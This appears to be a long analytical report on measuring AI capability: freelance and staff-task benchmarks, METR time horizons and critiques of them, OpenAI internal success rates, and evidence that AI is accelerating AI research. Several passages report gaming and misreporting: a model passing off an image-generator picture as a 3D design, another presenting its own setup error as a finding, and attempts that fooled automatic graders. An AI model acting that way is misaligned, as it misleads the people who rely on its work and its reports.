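If an agent has a 1% chance of error at each step of a 50-step task, repairing nine mistakes out of ten raises its chance of success from 60% to 95%, the same gain as making a tenth as many mistakes. The ability to repair mistakes is probably a large part of why coding agents can work for days. Failed tests reveal that something is wrong with a program, usually before any harm is done. A bad assumption in a business plan produces no comparable signal, and some mistakes, such as an email to the wrong client, can't be undone.

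Models are not very good at finding their own mistakes without an outside signal. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports recent results from the Remote Labor Index, a test in which agents attempt real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The agents tended to overrate their own work. The organisers got better results by adding a second agent that reviewed each piece of work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision.

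An AI reviewer can have the same weaknesses as the AI whose work it checks, though. The organisers also built an AI judge and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on older models. This judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted only 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and produce realistic pictures of it. Its 3D model was crude, so it made an attractive picture with an image generator instead. A judge can catch this only by opening the 3D file in the right program, and current agents are poor at using such programs.

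In work like the freelance projects, missing skills seem to matter more than the number of steps. Models succeeded about as often, or slightly more often, on projects that take professionals longer. If failures came only from compounding errors, the success rate should have fallen with length. Models failed at some work that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music, and finished some coding that would take a person hours. With so few successes, though, a modest effect of length would be hard to detect.

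### Easy questions, asked many times

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measures reliability on questions that most people find easy. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The exam has 544 questions in groups of four, and the questions in each group need the same skill but differ in details such as names or layout. Models have to answer without tools.

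The five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. The researchers also ran each question six times and used the results to estimate how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, which is 16 correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 86%. Some other models did far worse.

If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, a model would get 16 in a row right only 61% of the time. The actual figure is much higher because the mistakes cluster. Models get most groups right almost every time and fail repeatedly on a few. That helps an employer who can find out in advance which tasks to keep for people. But it makes the common remedy of asking a model the same question several times and taking the most frequent answer less useful, because this works well for random slips but badly for questions the model usually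 gets wrong.

The 86% figure doesn't measure how models do on easy tasks in general, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model from an earlier set had failed. Individual human raters, working without calculators or other aids, got 90.8% of the original questions right, even after the researchers had dropped any question that more than one rater in four missed. So on a single try the best models were more accurate than a typical rater. Each rater answered only the original question in a group, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86%.

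Visual perception accounts for 73% of the wrong answers, a smaller imbalance than it seems because 58% of the questions include a picture. But letting a model reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text, so developers may need to fix this weakness in training. The weakness matters for office work, much of which happens in programs designed for someone looking at a screen. METR (2026) noted in January that the tasks models could complete by operating a computer visually were 40 to 100 times shorter than the software tasks they could complete, partly because of poor perception.

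### Grading models as employees

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the results published in October. The tasks included planning research projects, analysing data and designing graphics, and models had to gather much of the context themselves. Epoch graded the results by the standards it applies to its employees. A score of 100% meant that Epoch could hand the task over to the AI.

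Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. Hong and colleagues say Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these pieces if a person had submitted it. They also warn that 65% doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to automating the work, because models may have met the easier requirements. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments somebody could run.

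Errors in open-ended work can be hard to repair. For example, Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A good human researcher might have made the same mistake with the limit, but would probably have wondered why so many answers were blank.

Epoch tested six models in November, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard for an employee on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which must make it harder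 for them to improve that output.

Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The two are roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score, so a model's index score is a poor guide to how useful it would be at Epoch. If the October and November results are comparable, Claude gained 17 points in one new version while Astra gained none, which is mixed evidence for slow progress.

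Epoch is a single small employer, and much of its work is research. The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of jobs and uses a stricter measure, the share of projects in which human judges consider the AI's work at least as good as a paid professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index was released. Less than eight months later, Fable 5, a predecessor of Fable 5.2, scored 15.8%. Models still fail at most freelance work by this standard, but a sixfold increase so quickly is hard to reconcile with the view that practical work is out of reach for decades.

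### Designing evaluations and scoring arguments

On 20 November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update to its tests of how long a task models can complete. The post covers abilities that matter for AI research, and some of the new tasks require judgment. In one, models design new tests of AI systems and METR's researchers score the designs. In another, models score philosophical arguments.

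METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, and models were worse than people at scoring the arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. According to the same summary, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Both statements can be true only if the bar is lower than actual usefulness or if the statements refer to different sets of designs. Either way, models have improved at a task that no program can grade.

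Philosophical arguments are a good test of judgment because a model can't run an experiment to check whether an argument is sound. They are also hard to grade, since the only available standard is what thoughtful people think of them. METR (2026) already included a task of this type in its September evaluation of Opus 5.5, using a dataset of rated conceptual arguments.

METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1, but limited this claim to "verifiable tasks". It relied mainly on a contest to train a small language model quickly. OpenAI has reported that its models do worse on work its employees assign than on METR's original tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from company data that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly exaggerate what models can do in practice.

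### Two tests of research taste

Research taste is the skill of choosing questions and experiments worth pursuing. Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether models have it.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data for a language model. The model decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a separate coding agent did the programming. The experiments could use up to 40 hours on a single AI chip. Twenty-four human experts worked with the same coding agent and limits, and the best human attempt at each problem served as the standard.

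Their main measure is

compute multiplier = chip time the expert needs to reach a score ÷ chip time the model needs to reach the same score

If an expert takes 40 hours to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, and its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores, regardless of how long they took, have doubled about every 15 months, with no acceleration. So models' speed at matching a good expert has improved faster than their ability to surpass one.

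Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) found much less ability with *TASTE*, a test in which a model reads two proposals for AI safety research and picks the better one. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts' choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. In November, Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models. Two of them scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. A model that guessed on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so the differences between models may be due to luck, but the gap between models and people is probably too large for luck to explain.

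Both results can hold because a model gets feedback on its ideas in TasteVal, while in TASTE it has to judge an idea before anybody has tried it. In TasteVal, a poor experiment soon leads to a poor score, so a model whose first idea is mediocre can still do well by trying other sensible ideas and learning from the results. TasteVal also supplies the research problem, so it doesn't test whether a model can tell which problems are worth solving. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge this and add that they chose tasks that give quick feedback and are easy to verify.

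The standard of success is different too. TasteVal uses measured results, whereas TASTE uses experts' preferences, and experts can be wrong about which proposals will work. A model with better judgment than the experts would lose marks on TASTE whenever it disagreed with them. But this can't easily explain scores near chance, because a model with good judgment should agree with the experts about the clear cases.

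The order of the options may also distort results on tests that offer two choices. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) reports that swapping the two options changed many models' answers to questions about taste. A model that always chose the first option would score about 50% if the better one came first half the time.

Two other studies suggest that models are better at producing ideas than at choosing between them. In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), six models read recent papers on language processing, proposed small follow-up experiments and ranked them. Another agent attempted all 415 experiments, and AI auditors judged 194 of them sound, valuable and new, which is a good yield. However, the study did not show that the models' rankings worked better than choosing the experiment a model had written down first. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI proposals, based on research up to 2025, with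 what people published in 2026. The models often found the directions a field took, but rarely the concrete approaches. Experts who did not know which proposals came from AI rated the AI proposals weakest on chance of success.

The experts gave their lowest ratings to AI proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper. A proposal can be good even if nobody has published anything like it, but the low ratings suggest that few of these were overlooked opportunities.

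A model's weakness at choosing between ideas matters less when the ideas are easy to test. If an experiment takes an hour on one chip, a lab can run all of the model's suggestions and keep the ones that work. Drug companies can't do that with clinical trials, nor can governments with laws.

### Whether judgment will catch up

This uneven record may mean that judgment lags behind coding and mathematics by a roughly constant interval. If the interval is a year or two, models will soon handle open-ended work as well as they now write programs. The improvement in METR's design task and the rising scores on freelance projects support this view. A smaller piece of evidence is that Epoch dropped basic chart-making from its test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that job.

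A more sceptical reading is that reinforcement learning can't improve judgment as much as it improved coding and mathematics because developers can't quickly score judgments, just as they can't quickly score new mathematical concepts. They would have to wait years to learn whether a research agenda was a good choice. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but cautioned that it may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

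Developers could ask people or other models to score the attempts instead, but training would then reward whatever impresses the judge. A model trained to satisfy the AI judge of freelance work might learn to produce more pictures like the fake bathroom. Human judges are harder to fool, but they are slow and expensive. They also often disagree on questions like which safety proposal is better.

Training by reward may still be able to teach judgment. People also develop taste with slow feedback, partly by studying past cases with known outcomes. Developers have many such cases. They can describe a past experiment and reward a model for correctly predicting its result, as long as the result was not in the model's training data. They could also build problems like those in TasteVal, where a choice that normally takes a researcher's judgment leads to a measurable result within hours. The skill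 might not carry over to decisions whose results take years to appear.

The evidence for a constant lag is also weak. The newer models did no better on TASTE, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. The lag seems more likely to depend on how much time and money it takes to find out whether a choice was good. If so, models should become good at choosing machine-learning experiments, as Opus 5.5 apparently has, long before they become good at choosing a company's strategy or a field's research agenda.

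That would delay AGI under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, which covers managers as well as programmers, but it is less reassuring about risk. Many experiments that make AI more capable produce a score within hours, while it can take years to learn whether a safety proposal was any good. Models may therefore become very useful for building more powerful AI some time before anyone can rely on their judgment about how to make it safe.

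## How fast task length and capability scores are rising

How soon models become that useful depends partly on how fast they are improving at tasks that software can check. The best-known measure of this is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The time horizon has grown exponentially since 2019, and many AGI forecasts start from that growth. If this growth carries over to ordinary jobs, it will be hard to argue that the gap between models and people will last for decades.

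### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, using the same instructions as the AI, and times them. If several people finish a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times, which is less affected by one very slow attempt than an ordinary average is. If nobody attempted or finished the task, a researcher estimates how long it would take.

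The version of the test that METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, lasting from about a second to more than 20 hours. A model attempts each task several times, using software tools, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. Staff also check for attempts that fooled the marking program. METR then fits a logistic curve, as METR (2026) explains in a note on its statistics. The formula is equivalent to

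chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, and h and β are numbers that METR fits separately for each model. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. A larger β means that success falls off more steeply as tasks get longer. The horizon at any other success rate p is

h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

which for 80% comes to h × (1/4)^(1/β).

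Suppose a model passes 75% of 30-minute tasks and 25% of 8-hour tasks. The curve through those two points has a 50% horizon of h = 2 hours, because 2 hours is four times 30 minutes and a quarter of 8 hours. The odds of success are three to one at a quarter of h, so 4^β = 3 and β is about 0.79. The 80% horizon is then 2 hours × (1/4)^(1/0.79), or about 21 minutes, which is almost six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

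METR finds the curve that best fits the results from 228 tasks, giving less weight to tasks that are closely related to many others in the set. To get an error range, it refits the curve thousands of times to random resamples of the tasks and attempts.

The time horizon measures the difficulty of the work, not how long an agent can run by itself. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. A model with a two-hour horizon doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the 90-minute to 3-hour tasks, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Short problems strung together don't count as a long task either, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks.

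### From minutes to more than a working day

The first four rows below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake, lowering recent models' figures by up to 20%, so the figures for 2025 are probably slightly high. The range for Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
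|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

In the original paper, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. With the larger set of tasks, METR found about the same doubling time, 196 days, for the whole period since 2019. The doubling time was shorter for recent models, at 131 days for those since 2023 (with a range of 107 to 161) and 89 days for those since 2024. A forum post about these results, *METR Time Horizons*, put the current pace at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, compared with about threefold a year before 2024.

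The same post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, because developers had been rapidly increasing the share of their computing power used for reinforcement learning, and that share can't keep multiplying once it is large. No clear sign of a slowdown had appeared by November. Kinniment and colleagues' update that month added tasks much longer than the old ones, and Newsroom America reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

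The error ranges have grown along with the horizons, because few tasks are hard enough to challenge the newest models. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the January task set. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's ability, though the results were consistent with a model roughly on trend. We can therefore be more confident that horizons are growing very quickly than about how long they now are.

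METR's statistical note shows how much a recent estimate can depend on how tasks are scored and which ones are included. Opus 4.6 failed a few very short tasks. When METR's analyst counted every task under 15 minutes as a pass, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled. The better results on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length. Leaving out the tasks that METR has made public cut the 50% horizon to about 7 hours.

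These choices affect the growth rate less. Opus 4.6 came out a little over eleven months after Sonnet 3.7, with a horizon twelve times as long, which implies a doubling every 3.2 months. If we use 7 hours for Opus 4.6 and keep the same figure for Sonnet 3.7, the doubling time is about 4 months.

It is also doubtful that each doubling represents the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take people 30 minutes, and difficulty rose steadily only beyond that. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This may have made progress in 2023 and 2024 look faster than it was,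 because the best models were then passing through the easier range. It can't explain the speed of progress since then, because Sonnet 3.7 was already beyond that range.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI calculates by combining many benchmarks, doesn't depend on METR's tasks or on timing people. Epoch estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model by finding the values that best fit all the known scores. This allows two models to be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. The scale has no natural zero, so Epoch set it to give Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. Hong notes that Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led the index in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the scores of Anthropic's models, including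 unreleased ones, have risen about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before. For the public models alone, one could argue that the pace has not changed apart from a single jump.

Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's work showed that a higher score need not mean a more useful model. Progress may also be uneven across benchmarks. Epoch found that progress had accelerated on three measures that lean towards programming and mathematics, but found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test that gives models no outside tools. That may be because developers have not aimed their reinforcement learning at this kind of work, or because there was too little older data to reveal a change.

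### Tidy tasks and the people METR timed

Witkin gives the harshest criticism of METR's graph, writing in *Against the METR graph* that it "cannot be saved". One complaint is that the tasks are too tidy, because a program can mark them all, none involves working with anyone else, and very few penalize a single mistake. Kwa, West and colleagues rated the tasks on 16 such "messiness factors", and no model passed more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result.

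METR concedes most of this, saying that agents do worse on messier tasks and that their performance drops substantially when people judge all of their work rather than relying on an automatic check. But METR also found in its original paper that models were improving at a similar rate on the messier and tidier halves of the tasks, so messiness seemed to lower success rates without changing the trend. It later found similar exponential growth in other fields, starting from very different levels. The 30% figure describes models from early 2025 and is now out of date.

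Another complaint is that METR's pay scheme gave most testers a reason to take their time. They earned $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses for finishing quickly and successfully, but only the fastest person on each task won the largest speed bonus. Witkin also estimates that each task had only about three successful attempts, mostly by people from METR's professional network.

Slow testers make the AI look better, because a task that should take one hour counts as two. Leaving out failed attempts makes it look worse. If someone gives up after five hours, the task probably takes longer than that, but METR's average ignores this. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, forum writer ErnestScribbler (2026) found that including failures raised horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were all too long or all too short by as much as testers usually differ, horizons would move up or down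 by a factor of 2.3. But doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

The usual defence of the graph is that if every human time is twice too long, every horizon is also twice too long and the growth rate is unaffected. Witkin replies that the human times may be off by a larger factor for long tasks. METR's testers were skilled, but often new to the code or working outside their speciality. On a few problems from METR's own software, the engineers who maintained it were 5 to 18 times as fast. A specialist can't save much time on a task that takes one minute, but could save a lot on one that takes ten hours.

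The time horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6, a factor of about 205 in 35 months, or a doubling every 4.6 months. If the human times for short tasks are right but a specialist would do the 12-hour tasks five times as fast, the doubling time becomes 6.5 months. If a specialist would do them 18 times as fast, it becomes 10 months, so even an error that large would only roughly halve the rate of growth. The times for short tasks may also be too long, because testers spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time on 5- to 15-minute tasks reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. If so, the true growth was faster.

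ErnestScribbler could not test one related possibility, that METR gave its harder tasks to better people, because METR has not released the necessary data.

Witkin also worries that models have seen the answers. By his count, around a third of the families of longer tasks in the original set had public solutions. METR's comparison is somewhat reassuring, since removing the public tasks changes most models' 50% horizons by only 5% to 10%. The exception is Opus 4.6, whose horizon drops by 40%, though Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. But METR counts only about 15% of its current set as public, so the comparison may miss some solutions that are available elsewhere.

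The shortage of long tasks is harder to dismiss. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that the original set had only six tasks of 2 to 4 hours, most of them cybersecurity contests, so a developer could raise its models' time horizon by training on such contests. METR has since increased the number of tasks of 8 hours or more from 14 to 31, but it timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated how long the others take. Its analysis suggests that such estimates are often wrong by a factor of two or more, and the estimates for the longest tasks are the most likely to be too high.

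In January 2026, one of the original paper's main authors listed its limitations for METR, and had no idea whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5. More seriously, developers can use reinforcement learning to train models on any task that a program can mark, so it is hard to build a test from such tasks without overstating what models can do in real work. A horizon of X hours doesn't mean that an employer can hand over every task shorter than X, because some work needs a success rate of 98% or more. Doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of automation either, because the remaining failures tend to be more complicated to fix.

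The author still defended the long-run growth rate. The tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000, so moderate errors in timing them barely change the estimated rate. But if METR systematically misjudged its longest tasks, it could have misjudged the acceleration in 2025. The author also warned against reading much into horizons of months or years, because no task in the set involves working with other people, as most long projects do. An AGI could arguably do a task of any length, so the horizon should at some point start growing faster than exponentially. But assumptions about how sharply that growth speeds up can move the AI Futures Project's date for fully automated coding from 2028 to 2050.

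### Success inside OpenAI

In autumn 2026, AI companies began to publish a different kind of evidence, on how often agents succeeded at work assigned by the companies' own staff. OpenAI published *Research acceleration* (2026) on 18 November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's main figures for tasks that agents completed without human intervention.

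| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The averages combine types of work with very different success rates. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models for users.

These are real requests, which makes them valuable, but nobody timed a person doing them. OpenAI described its method in a September post with the same main title. An AI agent reads the record of each session, judges whether the task succeeded and estimates how long a person would have needed. OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain. An AI judge may be too generous, as the judge of freelance work was, and an error in the time estimates would put tasks in the wrong row. According to the September post, people had stepped in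 at least once in more than half of the *successful* tasks of 4 to 8 hours over the previous six months.

By METR's measure, the best models of early 2026 could complete 12-hour tasks half the time. In October, newer models inside OpenAI completed 2- to 4-hour tasks slightly less than half the time.

### Naam's comparison

The technology writer Ramez Naam emphasized this contrast in the essay on AI forecasts mentioned earlier. METR had no reliable horizons for the newest models, so Naam used horizons estimated from their ECI scores and compared them with internal data from OpenAI and Google at 80% success. For the companies' own models, the estimated horizon was 33 times as long as in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as in Google's. The estimated horizon of the best models on 1 September was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply that agents could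 reach 80% success only on tasks of up to about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

Naam concludes that the famous charts are badly misleading about both the present and the future, and lists three replies from critics.

One explanation for the gap is that the ECI may not be the best measure. The 26.7-hour figure looks fragile because it extrapolates far beyond the tests it is supposed to summarise. With the slope from the worked example, an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours would correspond to a 50% horizon of about 150 hours, and METR's January set had no task longer than 30 hours. But this can hardly explain the whole gap, since a 33-fold difference remains when the comparison is limited to the companies' own models.

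Another reply is that Anthropic may be far ahead. Naam criticises Anthropic for not publishing comparable data, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had to leave out most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A lead at Anthropic could explain why the ratio rises from 33 to 133 when the comparison is with the best model anywhere, but it can't explain the initial ratio of 33.

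Critics also point out that some tasks may be impossible, such as fixing a program without access to a necessary file or making an improvement that no one could achieve. METR removes broken tasks from its tests, but real work still includes them. If 10% of requests at every length are impossible, an agent must succeed at 89% of the possible ones to reach 80% overall. With a β of 0.66, that cuts the measured 80% horizon to just over a third of its length. If more than 20% of requests are impossible, even a perfect agent has an 80% horizon of zero.

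The gap may also come partly from whose time is counted. METR counts the time of a capable person who is new to the project. OpenAI's description doesn't make clear whether its estimates assume such a person or a researcher who knows the code. If they assume the researcher, the same task will look much shorter in OpenAI's data. The engineers who knew METR's software were 5 to 18 times as fast as its testers, so this difference could account for a large part of a 33-fold gap.

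These points make the exact ratios doubtful, but a METR horizon of a day still doesn't mean that a model can reliably do a day of somebody's job. METR never claimed that it did, though Naam is right that many people have read the graph that way.

### How much time a 133-fold gap represents

When something grows exponentially, a large error in estimating its level may cause only a small error in predicting when it will reach a given level. The delay is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings needed to close the gap, which is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the two levels.

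| Gap | Doublings | Delay if horizons double every 3.6 months | Delay if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33-fold | 5.0 | 18 months | 35 months |
| 41-fold | 5.4 | 19 months | 38 months |
| 133-fold | 7.1 | 25 months | 49 months |
| 177-fold | 7.5 | 27 months | 52 months |

If Naam is completely right about models' level of ability, and real work improves as fast as METR's tasks, the forecasts he criticises are about two years too early. At METR's older, slower rate, they are about four years too early. Either delay would matter a lot to someone planning for 2027, but would not put AGI decades away. A delay of decades would require real-world ability to grow much more slowly than benchmark scores.

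Naam argues that the gap is widening. At 80% success, OpenAI's internal task horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend or AI 2027, a well-known forecast of rapid progress, would predict. This is the most important claim in the essay, because we can't treat a gap that widens every month as a fixed delay.

OpenAI's published percentages allow a rough check. Suppose the tasks in each row are typically near the middle of that row's range on a logarithmic scale, at about 2.8 hours for one row and 5.7 hours for the other. Fitting METR's curve to each month's two points gives the following.

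| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The October figure for 80% is close to the 12 minutes implied by Naam's ratio, which is some reason to trust the method. But the 80% figures are very uncertain, because they extend a curve fitted to tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. The 50% figures are more reliable, particularly for October, when the success rate on tasks of 2 to 4 hours was 46%.

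On this reading, both sides are partly right. Inside OpenAI, the length of task that agents can do half the time has been growing at a rate between METR's old trend and its recent one, while the length they can do reliably has hardly grown. In METR's own tests the two have risen together, so the gap inside OpenAI looks like a real difference between benchmarks and work. The choice of success rate therefore matters a lot, because a 133-fold gap would take about three years to close if task length doubled every 5 months, but about eleven years if it doubled every 19 months.

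These growth rates could be too low or too high. OpenAI reports that its researchers now give agents higher-level and longer tasks than they did in January. If the tasks in each row have also become harder, agents have improved more than the percentages show. On the other hand, researchers may have learned what agents are good at and stopped giving them other tasks, which would make the improvement look too large. The data also cover only seven months at one company.

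The slow growth at 80% could have two causes. Agents may fail at a roughly constant share of short tasks because the requests are vague or impossible. In that case the 80% horizon will stay short however capable models become, and it is weak evidence of the distance to AGI. Or agents may fail because they don't know things that any employee would have learned in the first few months, in which case the slow growth would reflect their lack of lasting memory. OpenAI could help separate these explanations by publishing agents' success rates on tasks of under an hour, along with its own staff's success rates on the same requests.

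Which success rate matters also depends on the use. A company that wants to replace an employee needs at least 80%, and usually much more. Someone using agents to search for security flaws can run a thousand attempts and throw away the failures, so the faster-growing 50% horizon, or even a 10% horizon, matters more there.

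## Whether AI is speeding up its own development

People did most of the research behind past growth in task lengths and benchmark scores. AI companies now use their models to write code, run experiments and suggest ideas for the next models, so progress could speed up. Someone who says AGI is fifty years away usually means fifty years of research at roughly the past pace. If AI does much of that research, it will take less than fifty years.

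Suppose AGI is ten years of research away at the old pace. At a steady double pace, the work takes five years. If the pace starts at double and then doubles every year, developers complete 2(2ᵗ − 1)/ln 2 old-pace years of research in t calendar years, so they finish the ten years of research in a little over two years.

| Research left, at the old pace | Steady pace of 1.3 | Steady pace of 2 | Pace starts at 2 and doubles yearly |
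|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 7.7 years | 5 years | 2.2 years |
| 30 years | 23 years | 15 years | 3.5 years |
| 50 years | 38 years | 25 years | 4.2 years |

If AI doubles the pace of research and the pace then stays constant, a gap that would have taken fifty years to close will take twenty-five. It hardly matters whether the original gap was thirty years or fifty if the pace keeps rising. The important question is therefore whether AI-accelerated research will produce AI that accelerates research further, which is much harder to answer than whether AI has sped up research so far.

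### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best public evidence is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews. It adds that METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

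According to a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic showed METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, forecasts for a future model, and figures on pretraining, reinforcement learning and computing power. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or to the unreleased models themselves.

The public part of the estimate uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

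When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make the rise since then look too steep. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the combined figure a poor guide to Anthropic's real progress.

Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It thought other causes had probably contributed in late 2025, and it was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the explanation.

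Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The removed material includes the reasons for the 80% figure. METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had removed something and whether a conclusion depended on it. METR says that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

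In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) calls the assessment "commissioned" and notes that it came out shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public. A company about to go public has an obvious reason to want investors to believe its progress is accelerating. However, METR's staff had not expected much acceleration. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

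Anthropic was also cautious in its earlier statements. In August, it reported publicly that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate only slightly below two in a confidential version of that report and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

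### Anthropic's policy threshold

The factor of two matters to Anthropic because its safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the two conditions for meeting it. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI doing the research, rather than more computing power or other resources.

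In a securities filing at the start of November, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, read METR's findings as showing that the company had already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had crossed the company's early-warning threshold, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

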